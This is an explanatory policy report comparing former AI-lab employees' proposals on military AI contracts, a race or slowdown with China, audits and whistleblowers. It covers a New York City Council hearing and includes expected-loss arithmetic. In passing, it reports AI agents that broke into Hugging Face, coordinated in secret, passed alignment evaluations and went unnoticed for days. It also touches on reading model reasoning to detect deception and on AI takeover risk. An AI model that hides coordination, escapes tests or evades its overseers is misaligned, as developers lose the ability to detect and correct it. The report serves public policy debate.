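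The reviewers could not block a contract. The chief executive or chief scientist could overrule them, but the company's AI staff would learn from an annual report how often that had happened. The company could dissolve the review body only after giving those staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved violations. Turner hoped this would prevent a repeat of 2025, when Google dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles.

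This is a modest check, because a company willing to put up with unhappy engineers could overrule its reviewers every time, and the public would never see the report. Turner's plan also let the chief scientist appoint all seven members because Turner was, in his words, "betting everything on Jeff". If Google had adopted the plan, Dean's departure would have tested it within months, though Turner had provided for the body's chair to take over the chief scientist's powers.

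### Google's terms, OpenAI's and the ones Anthropic refused

Google's terms are known from a report by The Information, relayed by Reuters. OpenAI published extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) describes what Anthropic's chief executive had turned down.

| | Terms Anthropic refused | OpenAI | Google | Turner's proposal |
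|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | Any lawful use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | Only uses that meet both standards |
| Autonomous weapons | No exception | AI may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | AI "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | A person must judge each attack |
| Domestic surveillance | No exception | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | No profiling from bulk data without facts about the individual |
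| Safeguards | Anthropic would remove them in both areas | OpenAI keeps full control | Google must help adjust them on request | Company keeps monitoring and the power to suspend |

Under its contract, Google also has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Turner reads "should not" as a wish with no legal force, and the veto clause strongly supports that reading. In practice, Google seems to have accepted nearly the same terms that Anthropic refused, plus a statement of good intentions.

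OpenAI got more safeguards, in that its models run only in the cloud, with its own filters and with cleared staff involved. It argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. But a model in the cloud could still help choose targets for a weapon elsewhere, so Turner's standard covers every part of a targeting system.

The limit on weapons in OpenAI's contract also depends on what law and Pentagon policy require. The company says the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) reports that a reader disputed this on X because the text refers to "applicable law", which could mean the law at the time of use. The difference could soon matter because in June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

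Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's assurances on domestic surveillance "misleading at best". OpenAI added the ban on tracking Americans with purchased data on 2 March, three days after announcing the deal. The ban addressed a real gap, because a contract that forbids only unlawful surveillance would permit such tracking. Amodei had pointed out that the government may legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

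### The case for military access

Google told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to join a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). A spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm programme, as Tom's Hardware reported. Turner took this as a sign that Google's ethics review sometimes works. He doubted that the review could do much under the new contract, because the military does not have to tell Google what it uses Gemini for.

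Hassabis has argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes the government's case more fully. It argues that America's rivals are building autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight, so American forces need the best AI and must be sure of having it in wartime. A weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy expects it to work, and the enemy has less reason to expect that if a supplier can switch it off.

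The memorandum also argues that the military is democratically accountable because its chain of command leads back to the voters. Americans can vote out a president who misuses AI, but not Google's chief scientist. Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence once they are reliable enough.

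But a company can decline to sell something without taking command of the army, and the government can buy from someone else. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to similar contracts, according to Fortune (2026). The democratic argument also depends on voters and Congress knowing enough to object, which is doubtful when the work is classified. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it is still unsettled whether the labs, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide what the military may do with AI.

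Turner would prefer Congress to decide. His standards could lapse once Congress passed binding rules with independent enforcement, but only if the chief scientist and five of the seven reviewers agreed that the law was at least as strict. A defender of elected government could fairly object that this would let a company second-guess Congress as well as the president.

For now, Turner's plan is close to impossible to include in a Pentagon contract. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity" can disable an AI system the forces depend on, which rules out his 72-hour suspension. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies may grant waivers of up to a year. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms in April too, but he wanted Google to walk away from the deal if that happened.

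Anthropic's experience shows the risks of that. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed. A federal judge in San Francisco found one such designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one in September, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Yet Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency was still using Anthropic's Claude Mythos in June, so a lab with a good enough model keeps some bargaining power.

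In 2018, staff protests helped push Google out of Project Maven, a military AI contract. A Google researcher told Fortune (2026) that such pressure had become harder to apply as automation cut jobs across the industry. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October over military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

### A danger that slowing down would not remove

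Turner's proposal conflicts with the race argument over whether to trust the US government, but it does not address how fast anyone should build AI. Aschenbrenner wants a project led by that government because he fears what China would do with superintelligence, while Turner sees the US government as a possible source of harm. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence would give one government overwhelming power, limits on that government matter more. A lab that had merged into a state project could also no longer turn down a contract.

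Turner does not deny the threat from China. He argues that even if America needs autonomous weapons to hold off authoritarian rivals, Google could supply AI for the uses it considers ethical and refuse the rest. Slowing AI development would not settle how governments may use it. Kokotajlo's plan for a slowdown would have governments control the supply of chips, and today's models can already help an agency sift through personal data.

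Turner shares one fear with people who worry about loss of control, which is that a model's deception could go unnoticed. Labs look for deception by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Turner suspects that Gemini will run on sealed military servers where, by default, nobody trained to detect deception will read that reasoning. He is guessing about the servers, but his point would apply to any lab that hands over a model and cannot see how it behaves.

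Zoë Hitzig, an economist who spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, also left over how a company uses existing AI. She resigned in February 2026, on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay that week, she wrote that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She feared that OpenAI would come under growing pressure to use this information to manipulate people, though she did not consider advertising wrong in itself. Her proposals included having business customers subsidise free users, and creating an independent body with binding power over how the company uses conversations for advertising. Turner, who was trying to persuade Google's management to accept his plan, asked only for an advisory body.

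## Where the proposals fit together and where they conflict

On 5 October 2026, three former employees of frontier AI labs testified before the New York City Council. Jacob Coxon wants to delay self-improving AI, Daniel Kokotajlo wants an agreement with China, and Alex Turner wants limits on military use. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had summoned all 51 members to examine the risks of AI and consider ten bills. It was the council's first meeting as a Committee of the Whole since 2022.

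The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Coxon appeared voluntarily and in person, while Kokotajlo and Turner testified remotely under subpoena.

### What the three witnesses said

Coxon told the council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. He said that towards the end of his time at Anthropic he had been trying to "automate" himself. Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that Coxon also said AI now wrote most of the code at the labs and people no longer checked it very carefully. Coxon can speak about the code from experience, so that part of his testimony is stronger evidence than his forecast.

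Kokotajlo focused on whether a lab would know that its safety work had failed. He compared the field to psychology rather than engineering, because labs train AI systems instead of designing them. He said the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", yet they coordinated in secret, and OpenAI took days to find out. He expected the labs to become even worse at noticing such problems.

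Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", so he evidently had reasons for campaigning on military contracts other than thinking loss of control unlikely. He told the council that Google's Pentagon deal came "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". The contract says that the AI "should not be used" for either without appropriate human oversight, but Turner considers those words unenforceable. He added that Google had signed while two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, were still evaluating his counteroffer.

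Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner all called for more oversight, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). Coxon asked for transparency and safeguards, and said AI could still bring tremendous benefits. Kokotajlo went further than the other two, saying America should "not let our own companies do something that risks our lives", even if China might later do something just as dangerous (quoted in BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*). Turner was particularly concerned about what the government may do with the technology. He also criticised Demis Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded oversight body.

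Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified too. Menin asked each of them to quantify the worst-case risk, and none could. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer also said labs should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could control it. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". A law enforcing Dwyer's standard would probably restrain the labs more than the bills before the council would, because it would apply before training began.

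Menin also asked whether the companies had liability insurance for a catastrophe. No company representative could confirm that they did, according to EPIC, a privacy group that testified. Miles Brundage hopes insurers will push labs to accept audits, but an insurer that does not cover catastrophes has little reason to demand an audit of catastrophic risk.

### The ten bills

Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, set out the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The bills are Introductions 2599 to 2606, 161 and 504:

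- Introduction 2602 would require a third party to validate an AI system before anyone could market, sell or deploy it.
- Introductions 2599 and 2603 cover chatbots and disclosure. Carl Wilson, who introduced 2603, said it would give consumers more information about how safe models are.
- Introductions 2600 and 2605 would let people sue AI companies and would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines. The lawsuits would cover harm from "jailbroken" tools, meaning ones whose safeguards a user has got around.
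- Introductions 2601 and 504 deal with reports of AI incidents and with deceptive deepfakes.

The package would also require a kill switch in AI systems sold in the city, according to *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026). Other measures cover emergency planning, protection for employees and contractors who report dangers, and the effect of algorithmic tools on jobs.

The Chamber argued that the definitions were broad enough to cover ordinary customer-service software, and that companies would have to obey standards nobody had yet written. It opposed the payments to whistleblowers but expressed general support for protecting employees and contractors who report safety concerns in good faith. California's legislators dropped contractors from SB 53 to satisfy opponents, so the Chamber's position leaves some room for a law that protects more workers than SB 53 does.

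For Coxon and Kokotajlo, the main weakness of the package is its limited scope. They fear what a lab in California might do with a model before selling it. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a check on products sold in New York would not have covered it. The whistleblower payments could cover more of what happens inside a company, but a whistleblower would receive a share of a fine only if the company had broken a rule that carries one.

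A city also cannot negotiate with Beijing or write the Pentagon's contracts, and its laws may not last. The Trump administration has set up a unit to challenge state AI rules in court. It sued Colorado first, and five weeks later the state drastically weakened its law, Gioino reported. Menin argues that cities should act when Washington doesn't, and that New York already regulates barber shops and nail salons.

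### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Main danger | Who should act | Instrument | Effect on speed | Stance on China | Trust in government and companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | China gets superintelligence first; loss of control | US government | Secure labs, then a merged national project | Faster, with a short slowdown near the end | Gain a two-year lead, then negotiate | High in the US government, low in labs |
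| Dario Amodei and Anthropic's founders | Misaligned AI; authoritarian states in the lead | Labs, then Washington, then other governments | Evaluators inside labs, common standards, speed limits | Slower, by a year or two if possible | Keep export controls and seek a deal | Moderate in both, with outside checks |
| Right to Warn signatories | Companies hide risks | Companies; legislators have since acted | Anonymous channels, protection from retaliation | None directly | None | Low in companies; they want effective government oversight |
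| Miles Brundage | Nobody can verify labs' claims | Private auditors under public supervision | Four levels of audit | Little directly | Seek a deal while still competing | Low in companies' word; moderate in government |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Loss of control | US and Chinese governments | Joint control of chips, a shared capability ceiling | Superintelligence delayed from 2030 to 2040 in his scenario | Negotiate now and accept a tie | Low in labs; inspections replace trust between governments |
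| Jacob Coxon | Self-improving AI escapes control | Labs together, then governments | Limit on self-improvement, perhaps a temporary ban on better models | Slower, for an unstated time | Fear of China may be exaggerated; seek wider agreements | Low in companies acting alone; wants governments involved |
| Alex Turner | Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | AI companies, until Congress legislates | Contract limits, monitoring, power to suspend service | None | Help with defence, but only for uses the company considers ethical | Low in the current US government; limited in company managers |

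The proposals from Brundage, Turner and the signatories would barely affect the pace of development, so a government could adopt many of them under either a race or a slowdown. A state-run race would interfere with some of them, however.

### How one proposal can make another work

Whistleblowers and auditors can make up for each other's weaknesses. Whistleblowers mostly report failures, while an auditor examines the company systematically but can read only a sample of its records. If an engineer tells the auditor that a training run is missing from the declared list, the auditor knows which logs to request and can check whether the engineer misunderstood what happened.

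SB 53 protects staff who report to certain people, but outside auditors are not among them, so an employee who confides in one may be taking a risk. Legislators could extend the protection to reports made to accredited auditors, which would also give the 2024 signatories the independent channel they asked for.

Audits could support an agreement between labs. One limit suggested by Kokotajlo's colleagues would let a lab use only 5% of its computing power to make models more capable. A lab with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its allowance would be 3.6 million. If an auditor could account for only 90% of the chip-hours, the unexplained 7.2 million would be twice the allowance, and the lab could break the limit without the auditor being able to prove it. Audits would have to account for computing power to within a few per cent for such a limit to be of much use.

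Auditors are better suited to checking this kind of limit than the one the group prefers in principle, a maximum monthly risk of an AI takeover. They can count chip-hours using existing concepts, even if the equipment needs work. To estimate takeover risk, they would need to know whether a model is deceiving its makers. Kokotajlo's own testimony about the Hugging Face agents is evidence against relying on auditors to detect such deception.

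Coxon's proposal gains the most from being combined with others. He has not defined self-improvement or said who would inspect for it. A limit on computing power for AI research would give him a working definition of self-improvement, and Brundage's auditors could do the inspecting. Turner's plan already calls for a neutral auditor to verify how a government customer uses the AI, but Brundage designed his audits for labs rather than armies.

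Former employees who disagree about how fast AI should advance agree that labs should guard their models against theft. Aschenbrenner wants to stop China from stealing the technology behind America's lead. Kokotajlo's group wants to stop theft because a slowdown achieves less if someone outside the agreement can copy the best model. Brundage would have auditors check how well labs protect their model weights. A government could improve lab security before deciding whether to race or slow down.

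### An American lead or a shared ceiling

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner would disagree about how to respond if China offered to let inspectors into its data centers in exchange for both countries accepting the same limit on how capable their models could become. Kokotajlo would want Washington to accept, while Aschenbrenner would want it to refuse until the United States had a lead of about two years, because a shared limit would stop the country from building that lead.

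Amodei wants to preserve America's lead while negotiating with China on safety. He would maintain export controls and use some of the time gained to make models safer. That works if the slowdown is modest enough for America to slow down alone without losing its lead. But a ceiling that binds both countries equally removes the advantage that the controls protect, and if the ceiling leaves America permanently ahead, China has little reason to accept it. Chinese critics may already see the plan as a way to keep America ahead. China has called the American pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026).

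Kokotajlo's testimony sharpened the disagreement. He said America should restrain its companies even if China might later endanger everyone, accepting that America could lose its lead as a result. For Aschenbrenner, losing that lead is itself the catastrophe. More inspectors would make Kokotajlo's deal safer, but they would not provide the benefits Aschenbrenner wants from an American victory.

The US government has sent mixed signals about working with China on AI. By mid-September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's next meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). About two weeks later, and a week before the New York hearing, Trump repeated that the two countries would compete on AI rather than work together, BKReader reported.

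### Secrecy and disclosure

Proposals for secrecy and proposals for openness often concern different information. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo would both keep model weights secret. The signatories of the 2024 letter exempted trade secrets, and Brundage would let auditors see sensitive material without publishing it. A lab can tell the public that its agents escaped, or that it cut a safety test short, without explaining how it trains its models.

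The proposals are harder to reconcile on training methods. If a lab found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the chips, Aschenbrenner would guard the method as a national secret, since China could use it to make up for having fewer chips. Kokotajlo's Plan A would require the lab to publish it, a rule meant to discourage companies from looking for such methods at all.

If the lab found a more efficient training method anyway, publishing it would help a cheat. Using the 1.5% of the world's chips that inspectors might miss, the cheat could do training that used to take 15%. Secrecy would prevent this unless the cheat stole the method, but it would also keep the public and most scientists from seeing how fast the danger was growing. A government has to choose between the two, and it cannot reverse a decision to publish.

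Tight security would also limit whistleblowers. Congress could give researchers in Aschenbrenner's project a protected way to report concerns to an inspector with the same security clearance. But the researchers could hardly go to the press, which the signatories wanted to be free to do when other routes had failed. Even the nonprofit that wants to strengthen the federal whistleblower bill would not protect people who publish classified information.

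### Who can refuse the government

Turner's limits are hardest to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's national project. If an agency wanted to pick out protesters from a city's phone records, Turner would have the AI company refuse, and suspend service if the agency went ahead. Once the leading labs have merged into a government project, no separate company is left to refuse or suspend service.

Congress could write Turner's two standards into the law that created the project. Aschenbrenner wanted Congress to have a role, so he could accept legal limits. But the judges, legislators or inspectors enforcing them would first have to learn about classified work. A supplier that monitors its own servers may notice a violation much sooner.

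The White House has already chosen between these arrangements for its current contracts. Its national security memorandum rules out an off switch controlled by the supplier. The memorandum's argument about reliability in wartime would apply even more strongly to a system that determined which country was dominant.

Kokotajlo's plan conflicts with Turner's less directly. Companies would still train and sell models, so Google could turn down a military contract. But Google would need a government licence for its data centers, and an administration could threaten to withhold it. A licensing law could reduce that danger by listing the grounds for refusal and letting companies appeal to a court. Turner's distrust of the government is a reason to draft such a law carefully, and it applies to any slowdown the state enforces.

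### What a timetable can settle

Advocates of transparency and advocates of a pause disagree largely about what should come first. Kokotajlo argued for transparency alongside Dean Ball, a sceptic of regulation, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the tools to slow AI development before anyone decided to use them. Publishing test results or admitting auditors makes a later pause easier to enforce without committing a government to one.

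There may be little time to put these proposals into practice. Neither Brundage's stronger audits nor the monitoring equipment for Plan A is ready, and Kokotajlo's forecasters think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, "transparency now and a pause later" could mean no pause before AI reaches the point that the pause was supposed to delay. A government that believed the forecast would need a cruder first step, such as a temporary limit on using chips for research, which it could replace when better checks were ready.

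The dispute over military use can also narrow if company limits are temporary. Turner offered his standards as a stopgap until a new law was in place, so someone who thinks elected officials should decide can accept them for a while. Turner's insistence that company staff judge whether the law was strict enough would still conflict with that view.

Export controls might also fit into a sequence. Washington could keep them until Chinese inspections began and then relax them in stages, which would give Beijing a reason to comply. This would bring Amodei and Kokotajlo closer together. It would not satisfy Aschenbrenner, who sees the controls as a way to win the race and would not trade them away before America has won.

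Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both want an agreement eventually, but they disagree about more than the order of steps, because the first step limits what can follow. Racing first changes the agreement a country can get later, since inspectors will have more chips to find and each side will trust the other less. A country that accepts a ceiling first cannot build the lead that Aschenbrenner considers essential to bargaining. If America keeps its training methods secret until a treaty is signed and then publishes them, it gives up part of that lead on the day of signing.

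A merger of the labs would be similarly hard to reverse. For Turner's limits to survive the merger, Congress would have to pass them first, while companies could still refuse to take part.

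## Why people from the same labs reach opposite conclusions

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo both left OpenAI in April 2024. They both expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and thought superintelligence could end in catastrophe. Yet Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the AI race with China, while Kokotajlo wants the two countries to call it off. Differences like this might come from the jobs people did, their beliefs about matters outside the lab, their values, how and when they left, or what they gain from their present work. Each explanation fits only some former employees.

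### Jobs and access

Miles Brundage's former job helps explain his conclusions. He spent six years on policy research at OpenAI, saw that labs decide for themselves how much outside scrutiny to accept, and now wants outside auditors to examine them. An engineer who spent those years training models might never have noticed the problem.

The work people did at the labs doesn't easily explain some of these disagreements. Aschenbrenner and Steven Adler both did safety work at OpenAI in overlapping years, but only Adler opposes the race to AGI. Jacob Coxon worked on making models more capable, yet he is not one of the optimists.

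Surveys find that opinions vary with occupation. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry 3.57. The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

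Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and roughly ten of them were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship. People who already fear AI are also more likely to choose safety work, so the gap doesn't show that the work made them afraid.

### Beliefs that lab work cannot settle

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree about whether a country could secretly break a treaty and win, and about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. These two disagreements explain their opposed policies better than anything in their careers does. Working at OpenAI could not teach them anything about the first question or settle the second.

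Alex Turner, too, fears an AI takeover, which might have led him to campaign for a slowdown. Instead, he spent his last months at Google DeepMind on a military contract. Forecasts about China or the pace of AI don't explain that choice.

Even so, a disagreement about one such belief can be enough to reverse a policy. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose a government has to choose between racing and slowing down. The harm to it would be 1 from loss of control and *d* from a rival's dominance. If the government races, it stays ahead but runs a 30% risk of loss of control. If it slows down, it cuts that risk to 10%, but a rival overtakes it with probability *q*. The rival is racing, so if it overtakes the government, there is a 30% chance that it loses control, which harms everyone, and a 70% chance that it keeps control and dominates.

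- Expected loss from racing: 0.3
- Expected loss from slowing: 0.1(1 − *q*) + *q*(0.3 + 0.7*d*)

Suppose two advisers agree on every technical risk and both think a rival's dominance would be half as bad as loss of control (*d* = 0.5). The first puts the probability that a rival would overtake at 0.1. Slowing then has an expected loss of 0.155, about half that of racing, so she recommends slowing. The second puts the probability at 0.6, which raises the expected loss from slowing to 0.43, so he recommends racing. Either would change their advice if their estimate of this probability crossed *q* ≈ 0.36, where the two policies have the same expected loss.

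| Expected loss from slowing (racing = 0.3) | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0 (a rival's dominance costs nothing) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| *d* = 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.265 | 0.43 |
| *d* = 1 (as bad as loss of control) | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

If an adviser assigns no loss to a rival's dominance, the loss from slowing is 0.1 + 0.2*q*. That reaches 0.3 only when the rival is certain to overtake, so slowing is never worse than racing. In the middle column, the advisers agree about the rival's chances, and the policy each one favors depends on how much they fear its dominance.

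A verified agreement works by lowering *q*. If inspectors cut *q* from 0.6 to 0.1, the second adviser should switch to recommending a slowdown, even though he hasn't changed his mind about China's intentions or about AI.

The result also depends on how much the delay reduces the risk of losing control. If slowing cuts that risk only from 30% to 25%, the break-even probability falls from 0.36 to 0.125. A person who thinks alignment will take many years can therefore see little point in a short American slowdown and still want a long one that binds China. Kokotajlo's group takes roughly that view.

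### What the illustration leaves out

The calculation assumes that a racing country always wins. If it still had a 20% chance of being overtaken, its expected loss would be 0.37 at *d* = 0.5, and slowing would be better whenever *q* was below about 0.49.

It also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, because a country's racing changes what its opponents think they have to gain. On that view, *q* depends partly on the policy.

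*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which two countries each choose to race or pause, based on their best response to the other. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both countries fear losing to the other more than they fear a catastrophe, they race, especially when they are almost level. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest. In between, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same. Some of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers who doubt their assumptions can substitute their own.

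The chance of being overtaken can also change during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that starts six months behind the leader. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of its early progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and by month 24 a follower that cheated could catch up in under six months. The agreement then needs more and more monitoring to deter cheating, until monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

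In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation lasts about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Both periods are shorter than the five-year pause in Kokotajlo's Plan A. They are not predictions, since Gan took several inputs from the AI Futures Project's own illustrative figures, but the example shows why a pause that is safe to enter may become unsafe to continue.

Verification can help by letting each side respond when the other breaks an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a country can quit a verified agreement suddenly, but if the other side detects this, it can quit at once too, so quitting first gains little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that the same information could be dangerous, because a country that sees its rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system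 first. The paper recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the benefits, much as Aschenbrenner wanted to offer some of them to China.

Governments and companies can also choose a middle course between racing and an irreversible pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which a lab stops capability research, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if others do not follow. This plan limits what the lab can lose. Irving admits that a company may find it hard to make such a promise, since it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding.

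Finally, the model has only two players, so it leaves out competition among American labs.

### Moral and political values

The illustration also assumes that a country's own victory does no harm. Turner rejects that assumption because he fears what the American government could do with AI that works as intended, so his values explain his campaign better than his forecasts do.

Kokotajlo says America should restrain its companies even if China later takes the same risk. He may be basing this partly on a moral judgement that a government is especially responsible for the risks it permits at home. The arithmetic leaves out this judgement because the expected loss is the same whoever causes the catastrophe.

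Differences in values explain much less of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei. Both want democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states and consider Chinese dominance a grave danger, but Aschenbrenner called for speed and Amodei now calls for a slower pace.

Research on public debate suggests that values play a smaller part in disagreements about AI than the debate's angry tone implies. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, meaning ones that would remain if the pair settled their other differences. On existential risk, 40% of these were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about what is good or bad.

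Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligence, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer many of them. The guests also mostly argued about how dangerous AI is. Values probably matter more when people discuss what a government should do, because they then have to weigh the danger against other things they care about, such as freedom from surveillance.

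### The exit and the next job

The date of Coxon's departure helps explain his proposal. He resigned after the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their tests. In his view, this made an agreement between labs easier to reach. Aschenbrenner published his essay two years before those events. But Amodei also came to support a slowdown during those two years, without resigning.

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the same month, so when they left can't explain why they disagree. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, while Kokotajlo resigned, but the grievance that being fired gave Aschenbrenner against OpenAI is an unlikely reason to want to outrace China.

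Aschenbrenner's opinions align with his financial interests, given what his fund invests in. Coxon is a counterexample, because he gave up his Anthropic shares and his proposal would probably reduce the value of the OpenAI shares he kept.

Even when someone's job matches their opinion, the opinion may have come first. Brundage helped found an institute to promote audits because he already wanted audits, and a person who expects superintelligence soon has good reason to buy shares in chipmakers. The job can still make it harder to change one's mind. Brundage's institute would lose its purpose if audits proved useless, and the AI Futures Project would get much less attention if it decided superintelligence was 50 years away.

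### How little discussion changes minds

If these disagreements came from misunderstanding, long and careful discussion should reduce them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the test, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

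The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The concerned group were mainly AI safety researchers and other specialists. The institute asked both groups to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

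Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in moderated video calls and had to summarise each other's views, which they generally did well. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of that small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress.

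The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning whether such a finding had been made would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

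The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the concerned group 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group began from what had happened to other species once a more intelligent one arrived.

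The study included only 22 people, whom the institute had chosen because they disagreed. The institute asked them how likely a catastrophe was, not how to prevent one. Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Coxon would probably all have belonged in the concerned group, so the study provides little direct evidence about why they want different policies. But if eight weeks of moderated discussion barely changed people's forecasts, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo are unlikely to reach agreement by exchanging essays.

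People who take part in adversarial collaborations elsewhere report more changes of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said the answer was complicated. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, but nobody can run an experiment now to test predictions about the year 2100.

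Past forecasting accuracy has not settled the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term predictions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Subject experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate by mid-2025, and both groups had underestimated AI progress.

Events may be more persuasive than arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Still, roughly three-quarters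 of all participants changed their answers by at most one point, and the question was about AI's importance rather than its danger.

Even if former employees agreed about the technology, they could still disagree about its effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists considered a scenario in which AI outperforms people at many tasks by 2030. Their 80% ranges for annual American economic growth in 2050 still ran from 1% to 7%. Given that uncertainty about growth, former insiders can hardly be sure how such AI would affect the balance of power between America and China.

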